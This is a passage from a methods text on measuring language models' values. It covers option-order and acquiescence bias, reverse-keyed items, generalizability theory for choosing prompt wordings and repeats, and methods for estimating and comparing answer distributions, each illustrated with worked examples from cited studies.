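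Neither average distinguishes an indifferent model from one that ignores the content. A model that always picks the first slot chooses the truth with probability 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so it averages 0.50 and looks neutral. Brucks and Toubia faced the same limit when they took the majority answer over all 32 prompts. They had drawn their sets at random, so neither of the two candidates should have won more often, and the majority answer was split 50:50 for both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. As they note, a coin toss would also pass this test. They therefore also compared answers about single words with a rough measure of similarity in meaning and found that aggregation made GPT-4 more accurate, but value questions have no such outside standard to check answers against.

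For this reason, a balanced average needs a *conflict rate* beside it, which is the share of items on which the chosen content flips when the options are swapped. With two options, the content flips exactly when the model picks the same slot both times, so it is easy to count which slot it was. The table shows what to expect with one answer per order:

| Model's behaviour | Average | Conflict rate | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
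| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the first slot | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Answers at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Firmly truthful on half of the items, firmly kind on the rest | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The example above, on every item | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The model in the example has a conflict rate of 0.56, nearly the same as the 0.50 for random answering, so the rate alone would not reveal its slot preference. The last two columns show that it repeats the first slot six times as often as the second, whereas a model that answers at random repeats both equally often.

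### Survey answers after balancing

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found this ambiguity on a large scale in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They tested 43 models, from small research models up to GPT-4, on 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey, covering topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. They read the probability of each answer letter and averaged over all answer orders, or over a sample when there were too many.

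With the options in their original order, answers depended heavily on each option's position. Every model had a substantial bias involving the letter A, and many small models chose the same letter almost every time. The bias remained when the researchers moved the label A to other positions, which supports Zheng and colleagues' view that labels affect answers independently of position.

After balancing, the base models gave almost equal probability to every answer on every question. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but it was nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

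A model that always picks A would produce an even spread of answers after balancing. An even spread is also reasonable for questions about sex or insurance, because a language model has no sex or insurance. The census questions alone therefore provide little evidence about values.

More importantly, in a repeat of the analysis on opinion surveys, including the World Values Survey, models appeared to agree most with whichever human groups had the most evenly spread answers. Earlier research had reported that base models best reflected people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, but according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, these were simply the groups whose answers were closest to uniform. Studies that measure how closely a model matches a population should therefore include the same score for an imaginary respondent who picks at random. If the model does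 no better, the match reflects how evenly the population's answers are spread rather than anything about the model.

These results are dated, since the newest models in the study were GPT-4 and Llama 3. More recent chat models gave unvarying answers about homosexuality in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, so they do not answer every value question evenly.

### Agreement bias

Changing the order of the options does not correct for a tendency to agree. For example, a model that agrees with most statements will choose "agree" over "disagree" for "People should obey the law even when it is unjust", whichever option is listed first. Its conflict rate will be zero, and it will appear to firmly support obeying the law.

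Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. They deal with it by including *reverse-keyed* items, on which agreement indicates less of the value. For obedience, one such item is "It is right to break an unjust law." A model that values obedience should agree with a statement favoring obedience and disagree with this one, while a model that tends to agree with any statement will accept both.

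On a rating scale with midpoint *m*, write θ for the position the model would report without any bias and *b* for its tendency to give high or low ratings regardless of content. The average ratings on the forward items (*F*) and the reverse-keyed items (*R*) are then

> *F* = θ + *b*
>
> *R* = (2*m* − θ) + *b*

The value moves the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias moves them in the same direction. Solving for each gives

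> θ = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2
>
> *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items of a five-point obedience scale and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Then θ = 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4 and *b* = (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. With only forward items, the model would have scored 4.2, making a mild leaning toward obedience look strong.

Models do not seem to share the human tendency to agree consistently enough for researchers to correct for it as a known bias. An early test, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), found effects in both directions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used far more questions, most of them about legal texts, and tested five models, including GPT-4o. He asked each question neutrally ("Valid" or "Void"?) and then in other forms, such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this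 clause is valid?" He concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. In German and Polish there was no clear pattern.

Braun's published counts do not support that conclusion well. A consistent model answers yes to the "agree" question exactly when it answers no to the "disagree" question, so it answers yes half of the time across the two. In English, most of the models leaned towards yes. Four answered yes 60 to 65% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. Braun reached the opposite result because he compared "no" answers to the "disagree" question with choices of the second neutral option, although "no" to that question corresponds to the first.

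Support for the first option fell when Braun changed the neutral question into a yes-or-no question. Another possible explanation is that the neutral version always listed that option first, so a slot preference may have inflated its count. Braun also used only one wording for each form, and some models may have misread "disagree". The direction of the bias remains uncertain, which is a good reason to balance the items instead of subtracting a standard correction.

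### Fifty-six models and 29 scales and tasks

The largest study of reverse-keyed items in language models is by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They tested 56 models, 46 open and 10 proprietary, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 and several Claude models. They used five personality scales from a 300-item questionnaire and 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking, but no measures of values.

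The main test follows from the two equations for *F* and *R*. Forward and reverse averages will be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias. The correlations for the five personality traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people, and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models.

Assuming that trait and bias are independent, the share of systematic variance due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2. By this formula, these correlations give a share of 81 to 90% for the models and 9 to 16% for people. Leaving out the five models that gave the same answer to every item only lowers the models' range to about 78 to 87%.

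A high share does not alone prove that the bias is large. If developers had trained all models to have the same character, the models would differ little in their real traits, and even a small bias would account for most of the differences between them. This explanation fits the panel as a whole poorly, because most models' trait estimates were near the midpoint, as expected from models that ignore item direction. It could still apply to the strongest models. The proprietary ones were less biased, and their typical bias was about the same as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly double on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to estimate a separate variance share reliably.

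The bias also makes questionnaires look more reliable than they are. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, rises with the average correlation between items. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between the models' answers was 0.61. A ten-item scale with that correlation would have an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent. On balanced scales, the correlation fell to about zero. Across all 29 scales and tasks, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the consistency of the models' answers, compared with −0.41 for people. A high alpha on a questionnaire with only "How important is …?" items is therefore weak evidence that a model has a stable value.

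Some models leaned towards high ratings and others towards low ones, so the bias was not simply a tendency to agree. Its source is unclear. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern when they reversed the order of the answer scale, but they analysed each order separately. Averaging over both orders would cancel some of the bias if a model prefers a particular number or position, but none of it if the model prefers the word "agree". It is also uncertain whether value questionnaires would show the same pattern, although nothing in the explanation is specific to personality or risk.

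### Writing reverse-keyed items

The easiest way to reverse a statement is to add "not", but this tests how well the model handles negation as well as its values. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked six models which of several answers to a problem were correct and then which were incorrect. In one case, GPT-4 listed C as correct and then as incorrect. On a scale where 0 means that the two replies always imply the same correct answers and 100 that the implied answers never overlap, GPT-4 averaged 40 and Llama 3 8B averaged 80. Models that made more errors on a separate negation test also tended to give more contradictory replies, though six models are too few to be sure of this. The problems were mathematical, so the size of the effect may differ for values.

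Negation does not explain the personality results. When Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse-keyed items without negation, the correlations between forward and reverse averages hardly changed. Still, negation is easy to avoid by stating the opposing view positively, as in "It is right to break an unjust law".

However, an opposing statement is rarely an exact opposite. Someone can believe that citizens should normally obey unjust laws and also that breaking a very unjust one is right. If a model accepts both statements for that reason, the formula will count its qualified view as bias. Using several pairs of statements reduces this risk, since they are unlikely to all leave the same room for a middle position. Human answers can also help test the items. If people who agree with the forward statements also tend to agree with the reverse-keyed ones, the statements are not really opposed.

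Item direction and option order can also interact. In Brucks and Toubia's experiment, GPT-4 chose the first option 70% of the time when asked which set was closer, but 56% when asked which was farther. Balancing only the direction of the question would not have fully removed this preference for the first option. Crossing direction with order is safer and takes four prompts for each pair of statements, since each statement appears with the answer scale in both orders.

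Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items and leaving the statements unchanged, which would take less work but has not yet been tested. This could cancel a preference for high numbers or for one end of the list, but not a tendency to choose the word "agree" wherever it appears.

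## How many prompt variants a stable estimate needs

A researcher who can ask a model only 1,000 questions could use 1,000 items once each, 100 items in ten wordings each, or 100 items in one wording, repeated ten times. One of these plans can be almost twice as precise as another, depending on what makes the answers vary. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, is a method for choosing between such plans. The researcher first runs a small trial to measure how much of the variation comes from each source, then uses the results to predict the reliability of untested designs.

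### Splitting the variation into components

The trial needs a *crossed design*, in which every model answers every prompt variant. Suppose three models answer a question about white lies in three wordings, and each cell of the table gives the share of "yes" replies:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
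| Model C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If each model had answered only one wording, a difference between two models could just as well be a difference between two wordings. The full grid lets the researcher separate them:

> answer = overall average + model effect + wording effect + remainder

Model A is 0.3 above the overall average of 0.5 and wording 1 is 0.1 above it, so together these effects predict 0.9 for model A on wording 1. The actual figure is 0.8, so the remainder is −0.1. The remainder contains chance variation between replies and any *interaction*, which here means that a wording moves some models more than others. In this example, changing the wording changes model B's figure a lot but doesn't change model A's.

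A variance component is the variance of one of these effects across all the models or wordings that the researcher might have used. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Square the nine remainders, add them up and divide by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. The remainder component is 0.04/4 = 0.01.
2. Take the variance of the three model averages, which is 0.09. Averages over three wordings still contain a third of the remainder variance, so subtract 0.01/3. The model component is 0.087.
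3. Do the same for the wording averages. The wording component is 0.01 − 0.01/3 = 0.007.

The subtraction can give a negative number when an effect is small. Analysts usually replace it with zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) did for automated essay scoring. An effect with a component of zero may therefore still exist, even though the trial could not detect it.

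### Projecting to other designs

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation between the models' scores that would survive a new draw of wordings. With *n* wordings, it is

> coefficient = model variance / (model variance + remainder variance/*n*)

For the white-lie question this gives 0.90 with one wording and 0.96 with three. According to the convention in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), 0.70 is adequate for conclusions about groups and 0.80 for decisions about individuals. To reach 0.80, the remainder variance divided by *n* has to be a quarter of the model variance, so

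> *n* = 4 × remainder variance / model variance

Here that comes to 0.46, so a single wording is enough.

The coefficient omits the wording component because a wording that raises every model's score equally does not change the differences between models. The component does matter for judging a model's absolute level, such as whether model B accepts white lies more than half of the time. Adding it to the remainder in the denominator gives the *index of dependability*, which is 0.84 with one wording.

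Both figures depend on how much the models differ, as well as on how noisy the prompts are. If the three averages had been closer together, at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, with the same wording effects and remainders, the model component would fall to 0.007 and the coefficient would fall from 0.90 to 0.40. It would then take six wordings to reach 0.80.

A reliability coefficient depends on how much the measured items differ, as well as on measurement error. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a language model grading answers to science questions, fixed its error rate at 4.72%, and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. A standard reliability coefficient moved from 0.01 to 0.68. A reliability figure for a value estimate therefore means little unless the spread across models is reported too. Zhu also points out that a study with only one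 prompt cannot estimate the variance due to wording, however often the researcher repeats that prompt.

No fixed number of variants or repeats works for every study. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) originally proposed a fixed number of repeats for research on which brands language models recommend, reporting a coefficient of 0.58 at five repeats and 0.81 at fifteen. He withdrew the proposal after finding that these figures matched the output of a synthetic data generator in his analysis code. In the corrected analysis, the coefficient at five repeats was 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 across five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts. Different questions bring up very different numbers of brands, so it takes few repeats to tell them apart.

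Żatuchin now recommends running a pilot and applying the rule *n* = 4 × remainder / variance of interest. His data are about brands, and a company he is affiliated with sells a product that uses the method, but the rule is ordinary algebra. The pilot is the weak point because one with only 150 answers can't settle how many repeats to run. The 0.27 estimate came from a pilot of that size and had a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.52.

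### What items, wordings and repeats each reduce

The coefficient describes comparisons between models. For the precision of one model's average score, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula. With *N* items, *V* wordings applied to all of them, and *R* repeats of each prompt, it simplifies to

> variance of the average = item/*N* + wording/*V* + (item × wording)/(*N* × *V*) + repeat/(*N* × *V* × *R*)

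The error from each source of variation shrinks only when the researcher samples that source more. Asking about more topics, for example, does not average out the effect of an instruction that accompanies every item. Repeating the same prompt helps least, because each added item or wording already reduces the error from variation between repeats.

The 1,000-question budget shows how much this can matter. Let the four components be 0.04 for items, 0.002 for wording, 0.01 for their interaction and 0.05 for repeats, on a scale from 0 to 1:

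| Plan | Item term | Wording term | Other terms | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 items, one wording, once | 0.00004 | 0.0020 | 0.00006 | 0.046 |
| 100 items, ten wordings, once | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.00006 | 0.026 |
| 100 items, one wording, ten times | 0.0004 | 0.0020 | 0.00015 | 0.050 |

Wording has by far the smallest variance component in this example, but it is the largest source of error in two of the three plans because they don't average over different wordings.

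The usual standard error, computed from the spread of scores across items, leaves out variation between prompts. In the first plan it would be √(0.1/1,000) = 0.010, but the true standard error is 0.046. Messing found that such estimates substantially understate the uncertainty. The problem gets worse with more items, because the confidence interval narrows around the average for one particular prompt. In one of his simulations, the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 42% to 7% as the number of items grew.

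As with a fixed set of paraphrases, the item term disappears if the researcher cares only about the items in the questionnaire, such as ten questions from the World Values Survey. The wording and repeat terms remain.

### Messing's measurements

Messing estimated the components in several kinds of evaluation, most of which use language models to judge other models' replies. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark, he crossed 141 items with five wordings, three judge models and three temperature settings, and ran every combination eight times. The 50,760 calls cost about $12. Disagreement between the judge models about particular items accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and prompt wording for about 4%.

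The components also show where extra spending stops being worthwhile. Three wordings and three judges without repeats would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one wording and one judge, at nine times the cost. The complete design would cut it by only a further 3%, at 120 times the cost.

Wording may matter more for values than these estimates suggest, because Messing deliberately chose similar wordings and calls his estimates of the wording effect a lower bound. A wording component also reflects the researcher's choice of wordings at least as much as it reflects the model, and a small change in that set can alter the result greatly. On MMLU, the knowledge test, he left out a fifth prompt that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of the replies were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had kept it and marked those replies as wrong, the share of variance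 due to prompts would have risen to 70%.

His study of political ideology is closer to a study of values. Four frontier models wrote free-text replies to prompts on five ideological dimensions. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) scored the replies in two ways, by rating each reply's conservatism from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two replies. The design had 54,000 calls for each method.

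| Source of variation | Rating from 1 to 5 | Choice between two replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differences between items | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Judge, on all items alike | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Judge, on particular items | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Unexplained | 9.1% | 31.4% |

With ratings, most of the variation came from real differences between the replies, but with pairs, the judges disagreed much more, so relying on a single judge would be risky. For both methods, Messing projected that adding items would cut the variance by around 40% and adding wordings by about 5 or 6%. He notes that the methods differ in more than the scoring rule, so the table does not isolate the effect of forcing a choice.

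For someone measuring a model's values, the main limitation of the ideology study is that it varied the wording of the judge's instructions, not the question put to the model. Its figures measure how consistently a judge interprets a given reply. They don't capture how the model's position might have changed if its own question had been reworded. A multiple-choice survey has no judge, so every wording effect acts directly on the model being measured.

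### Standard errors by item

In GYROval, the cultural benchmark of Didenko and colleagues, the median correlation between repeats of the same scenario was 0.985. The *design effect* measures how much information this costs:

> design effect = 1 + correlation × (repeats − 1)

For 30 repeats, the design effect is 1 + 0.985 × 29 = 29.6. A model's 6,750 replies therefore give as much information as 6,750/29.6 = 228 independent ones, about the same as the number of scenarios.

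Working from one average per item, which statisticians call clustering by item, can reverse a conclusion. Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models the scenarios in English and Russian and compared the answers on two value axes, a total of 22 tests. Eleven of the differences between languages were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing when they counted each reply as an independent observation, but none were when they treated each scenario as one observation. Russian may still shift the answers, since ten of the eleven models moved in the same direction on one axis, but 112 scenarios per axis are too few to confirm shifts that averaged about 0.03.

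### Spending a fixed budget

An early experiment by Wang and colleagues, which Didenko and colleagues summarise, compared repeated sampling with changing the option order. GPT-4 judged which of two replies was better. One plan spent the whole $6.38 budget on six samples, and the other split the same amount between samples and swapped positions. Agreement with the reference judgments was 60.9% with repeats alone and 62.5% with swapping. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. The gains are modest and the models are long out of date, but an improvement is expected because repeats alone can't cancel a preference for one position.

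Testing every item with many wordings soon takes a lot of computation. PromptEval, a method from the same period, avoids most of it by testing each wording on only some of the items. A statistical model borrowed from educational testing then estimates how difficult each item is and how much each wording helps, and uses these estimates to predict the missing results. According to Didenko and colleagues, PromptEval recovered the spread of MMLU scores over 100 prompt templates with the computation of two ordinary runs. Within a subject, the best and worst templates differed by about 10% on average, although the ranking of models averaged over subjects hardly changed.

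The same approach could work for values if the score recorded which option a model chose instead of whether it was right. It would probably work best for wordings that affect every item similarly. Predicting a missing cell is much harder when a word such as "deceive" reverses the answer to one question but doesn't change the others.

Messing's results on MMLU suggest using every available item before adding different wordings. By doing this with 200 items, he halved the error of a single-prompt evaluation at equal cost. A plan that asked everything three times wasted two-thirds of its calls. Value questionnaires tend to be short, so researchers using them will run out of items and should move on to different wordings sooner.

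### Changing the whole instrument

Paraphrases and reordered options keep the question format fixed. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied generalizability theory to a larger change, in which the researcher replaces the whole instrument. His subject is model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests of their own. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory between conversations and a reduction in human oversight. Five instruments each produced a score for every outcome:

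- a forced choice between two states of the world;
- a series of rising costs, stated in numbers, to find the point at which the model gives in;
- the same kind of series, stated in words;
- a direct question about the rate at which one outcome trades against another;
- a prediction by the model of its own choice.

The researcher ran everything five times, for 11,400 answers. The analysis needs a score in every cell, and only five of the eight models had complete scores. Because the instruments use different units, he rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to a common scale. The results therefore measure which outcomes a model accepts more readily than others.

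Three of his variance components determine the reliability of the differences between profiles. The part of a model's profile that stays the same across instruments has a variance of 0.0279. The part that changes with the instrument has 0.1963, and the variation between repeats has 0.3279. With *n* instruments and *r* repeats,

> coefficient = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/*n* + 0.3279/(*n* × *r*))

For one instrument and one repeat, the coefficient is 0.0279/0.5521 = 0.051, so about a twentieth of the variation that such a study reports between models would reappear with a new instrument. For five instruments and five repeats, the denominator falls to 0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131 = 0.0803, and the coefficient rises to 0.348.

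More repeats hardly help. With five instruments, the coefficient could not exceed 0.42 even with unlimited repeats, because only adding instruments shrinks the 0.1963 term. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 with five repeats would take 38 instruments (*n* = 37.5).

To check that this was not an artefact of the method, Hung generated 200 artificial datasets in which each model had one true profile that all the instruments measured. In the real data, 88% of the variance that distinguishes models' profiles depended on the instrument. In the artificial data, this share averaged 28% and never exceeded 44%. The real figure stayed between 78% and 93% whichever single instrument or model Hung left out.

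The coefficient varied widely around this average from one outcome to another. It was 0.894 for human oversight, where by the same formula three instruments would reach 0.80. It was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, memory and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation. A researcher could reasonably compare these models on human oversight, but would have no basis for comparing them on weight deletion.

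The figure of 38 instruments needs more caution than the 88% because it assumes that future instruments would be drawn at random from the same population as these five, some of which are closely related. In the profile averaged across models, the forced choice and the self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two series of costs at 0.86. If these pairs also correlate strongly on the differences between models, they have inflated the stable component, and unrelated instruments would agree even less.

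However, a more varied group of models might need fewer instruments. The five models' average profiles correlated at between 0.62 and 0.95, so there was little difference between them to detect. If such a group had a stable component twice as large, 19 instruments would suffice. Hung also used only one wording for each instrument, so some of the variation he attributes to the instruments may be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

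The study has other limits. Hung wrote it alone during a research sprint in August 2026. The rescaling removes any overall difference between models, so the study can't show whether one model is more accepting of these outcomes in general. The missing data are also not random. The three excluded models were Llama 3.1; Hermes, a version of Llama 3.1 that often hit the length limit; and Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18.4% of the questions and gave zero for every scored trade-off rate. A model that refuses to trade one outcome against another may well have an unusual profile. Questions about a model's own shutdown could also be less stable than questions about religion or family, on which training data contain a great deal of human opinion. Applying the figure of 38 to cultural values would require running the same design on them.

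### Rankings and levels

The difference between the coefficient and the index of dependability reappears in GYROval as a difference between rankings and levels. Didenko and colleagues wrote 224 scenarios, one for each combination of seven themes, four roles and eight aspects of value. In each scenario, a model chooses between two legitimate actions. Its score on one axis is the share of its choices that are secular rather than religious, and its score on the other is the share that are emancipative rather than obedient. The role determines whether the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges someone else's action.

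Scores depended strongly on the model's role. Averaged over twenty models, the score was 0.573 when the model acted as an agent and 0.797 when it judged another person's behaviour, a difference of 22% of the scale. Scores by theme ranged from 0.549 for science to 0.756 for family.

Rankings were more stable. Didenko and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings in the four roles with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four random ones. It was 0.74 on the emancipative axis and 0.51 on the secular axis, equivalent to average rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.35 between pairs of roles. The second correlation is low, but with only 28 scenarios per role on each axis, even perfectly stable models would have reached only about 0.56.

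The rankings are stable mostly at the ends of the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but models in the middle moved by nine places or more. T-lite, a Russian model, ranked 19th in one role and 4th in another on the emancipative axis. The benchmark can support a claim that a model is among the most emancipative of the twenty, but not one that the eighth is more emancipative than the eleventh.

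The shifts in level are less clearly measurement error, because judging a friend's decision and making a decision for a user are different questions, and a person might sensibly be more permissive about the first. The roles also use different scenarios. Language and temperature are better tests of robustness, because the scenarios stayed the same. Across eleven models, the rankings in English and Russian correlated at 0.90 on the emancipative axis and 0.79 on the secular one, and changing the temperature had even less effect. The benchmark never varied the wording of its prompts, so it provides no evidence about paraphrases.

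A more serious weakness is that the option order stayed fixed throughout. In 129 of the 141 items where Didenko and colleagues could automatically identify the direction of the options, the answer that counts towards the score was in the second slot. A model that prefers the second slot will therefore score too high in every role, theme and language. This consistent error makes the rankings look more stable, so a high *W* could reflect either a slot preference or a stable value. A pilot study reportedly found no large order effects, but its size and results have not survived. There is also no human baseline to show whether people would choose the emancipative option more or less often than the models do. Didenko and colleagues plan to rerun some of the models with the options in both orders, which would show how much of the ranking comes from option order.

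## Reporting a distribution of answers

Many studies record only one answer to each value question, the option that the model chooses most often or gives the highest probability. This modal answer hides how close the other options came. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for two options with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The modal answer is the same in both cases, although the model is nearly certain in the first and close to undecided in the second. The modal answer can also exaggerate a change, since with two options it switches when the probability of one falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

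An average score keeps more information, but it can still hide differences that the full answer distribution shows. A model that splits its answers to the religion question evenly between "very important" and "not at all important" averages 0.5, and so does a model that splits them evenly between the two middle options.

### Four ways to get a distribution

The methods differ in cost and in the access they need:

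| Method | Calls per prompt | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option-token probabilities | 1 | probabilities of the next token |
| Whole-answer scores | 1 per option | probability of any text the researcher supplies |
| Repeated sampling | often 5 to 10 | text answers |
| Stated percentages | 1 | text answers |

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and *option-token probabilities* are the ones for the answer labels. The researcher lists the options, reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the point where the answer should start, and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.48, 0.24, 0.06 and 0.02 become 0.60, 0.30, 0.075 and 0.025. Rescaling discards the other 0.20, which belonged to replies that start some other way, such as refusals.

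Reading token probabilities gives the whole distribution in a single call, without sampling noise, but only if the model answers immediately instead of reasoning first. It is also easy to read the wrong token, because "A" with a space before it is a different token from "A" without one. Shen and colleagues found that switching between the two could change the modal answer on more than half of the questions, so they counted both. Some commercial services return token probabilities. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, got them from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

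*Whole-answer scores* use the probability of the complete text, such as "A. Very important". Shen and colleagues take the inverse of each answer's perplexity, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and rescale the scores so they add up to 1. The method also works for base models that can't follow instructions. In practice it needs an open model, because the researcher has to score text the model didn't generate.

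*Repeated sampling* means asking the same question several times and counting the answers. It works with any model and any question format, including free text, but small samples miss rare answers. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. The chance would be 59% at a temperature of 1, so the small sample accounts for most of it. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the chance further by reducing the option's probability from 10% to about 4%. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used five samples at 0.7 as one of its methods.

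Replies without a valid answer need a counting rule here too. Shen and colleagues divide them equally among the options, so a model that often refuses appears to have no preference.

*Stated percentages*, or verbalised distributions, come from asking the model to write out the distribution, for example "A: 40%, B: 35%, C: 10%, D: 15%". This takes little compute and needs no special access. However, the stated percentages can differ a great deal from how often the model gives each answer.

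### Measuring the distance between distributions

To say how far a new prompt has moved a distribution, or how far a model is from a human population, one needs a measure of distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions *P* and *Q* with their average *M*:

> JS divergence = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over options of *p* × log(*p*/*m*). The *JS distance* is the square root of the JS divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the JS divergence and the JS distance both run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. KL on its own can become infinite when an option has zero probability in one distribution but not in the other, which happens often with small samples.

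The *earth mover's distance*, also known as the Wasserstein distance, is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a probability of 0.1 by two places on the scale costs 0.2. Shen and colleagues turn it into an alignment score:

> alignment = 1 − (earth mover's distance) / (number of options − 1)

Suppose a model answers the religion question under three prompts:

| Prompt | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all |
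| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variant 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variant 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The average of the original and variant 1 is 0.55, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.1. The two KL terms are 0.111 and 0.087, so the JS divergence is 0.099 and the JS distance is 0.32. Variant 2 gives the same result, because the JS measures don't depend on the order of the options. The earth mover's distance from the original is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for variant 1 and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for variant 2, which gives alignment scores of 0.9 and 0.7. Another common measure, *total variation*, is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.3 for both variants.

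The earth mover's distance suits rating scales, and the JS distance and total variation suit unordered options, such as a choice among four policies. The choice of metric can affect a study's conclusions. On the World Values Survey, Libovický found only a weak correlation between two common metrics, the mean squared distance and the KL divergence.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a bias towards populations with evenly spread answers, and none of these measures removes it. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely they matched the percentages stated by OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. Mongolia ranked second, even though the model's training data contain almost no Mongolian. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolia's nearly uniform distribution of opinions, though they don't rule out a real similarity.

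### How stable the distributions are

Shen and colleagues compared token probabilities, whole-answer scores and repeated sampling on 206 questions from the World Values Survey. For repeated sampling, they drew ten answers at a temperature of 1. They tested instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Bloomz, Falcon, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, along with some base models, all from 2024 or earlier.

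They asked each question in three prompt styles. One had only a general instruction, another started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and the last included a worked example about which animal lives in water. Separately, they reversed the option labels, so that "very important" went from A to D, and replaced the letters with other symbols such as 0 to 3. They used the JS distance to measure how much the distribution changed, and the *mismatch rate* to measure the share of questions on which the modal answer changed.

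Whole-answer scores were the most stable on average. Across prompt styles, they had the lowest JS distance for every model and the lowest mismatch rate for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. Neither sampling nor token probabilities consistently beat the other across prompt styles, but for the Llama and Qwen models, option changes affected sampling less. Larger models were more stable with every method.

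Results from all three methods still varied considerably. Changing the options had a sizeable effect even after Shen and colleagues averaged over the three prompt styles. Models that were sensitive to prompt style also tended to be sensitive to option changes, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.93 between the two mismatch rates, depending on the method.

The base models show why it helps to report both measures. Most of them changed their modal answer more often than their instruction-tuned versions did, yet their distributions moved less. The base models gave the options similar probabilities, so a small shift was enough to make a different option the most likely.

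Part of the advantage of whole-answer scores may come from how they are calculated. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and each full answer has four tokens. Once the model has written the letter, the other three tokens are almost certain, because it only has to copy the option. The geometric means of the token probabilities are then about 0.9^¼ = 0.97 and 0.1^¼ = 0.56, which rescale to 0.63 and 0.37. If a new prompt reverses the model's preference, so that A has 0.1 and B has 0.9, the JS distance is 0.73 for token probabilities but only 0.23 for whole-answer scores, even though the change in preference is the same. This flattening can't explain the lower mismatch rates, since it leaves the order of equally long answers unchanged.

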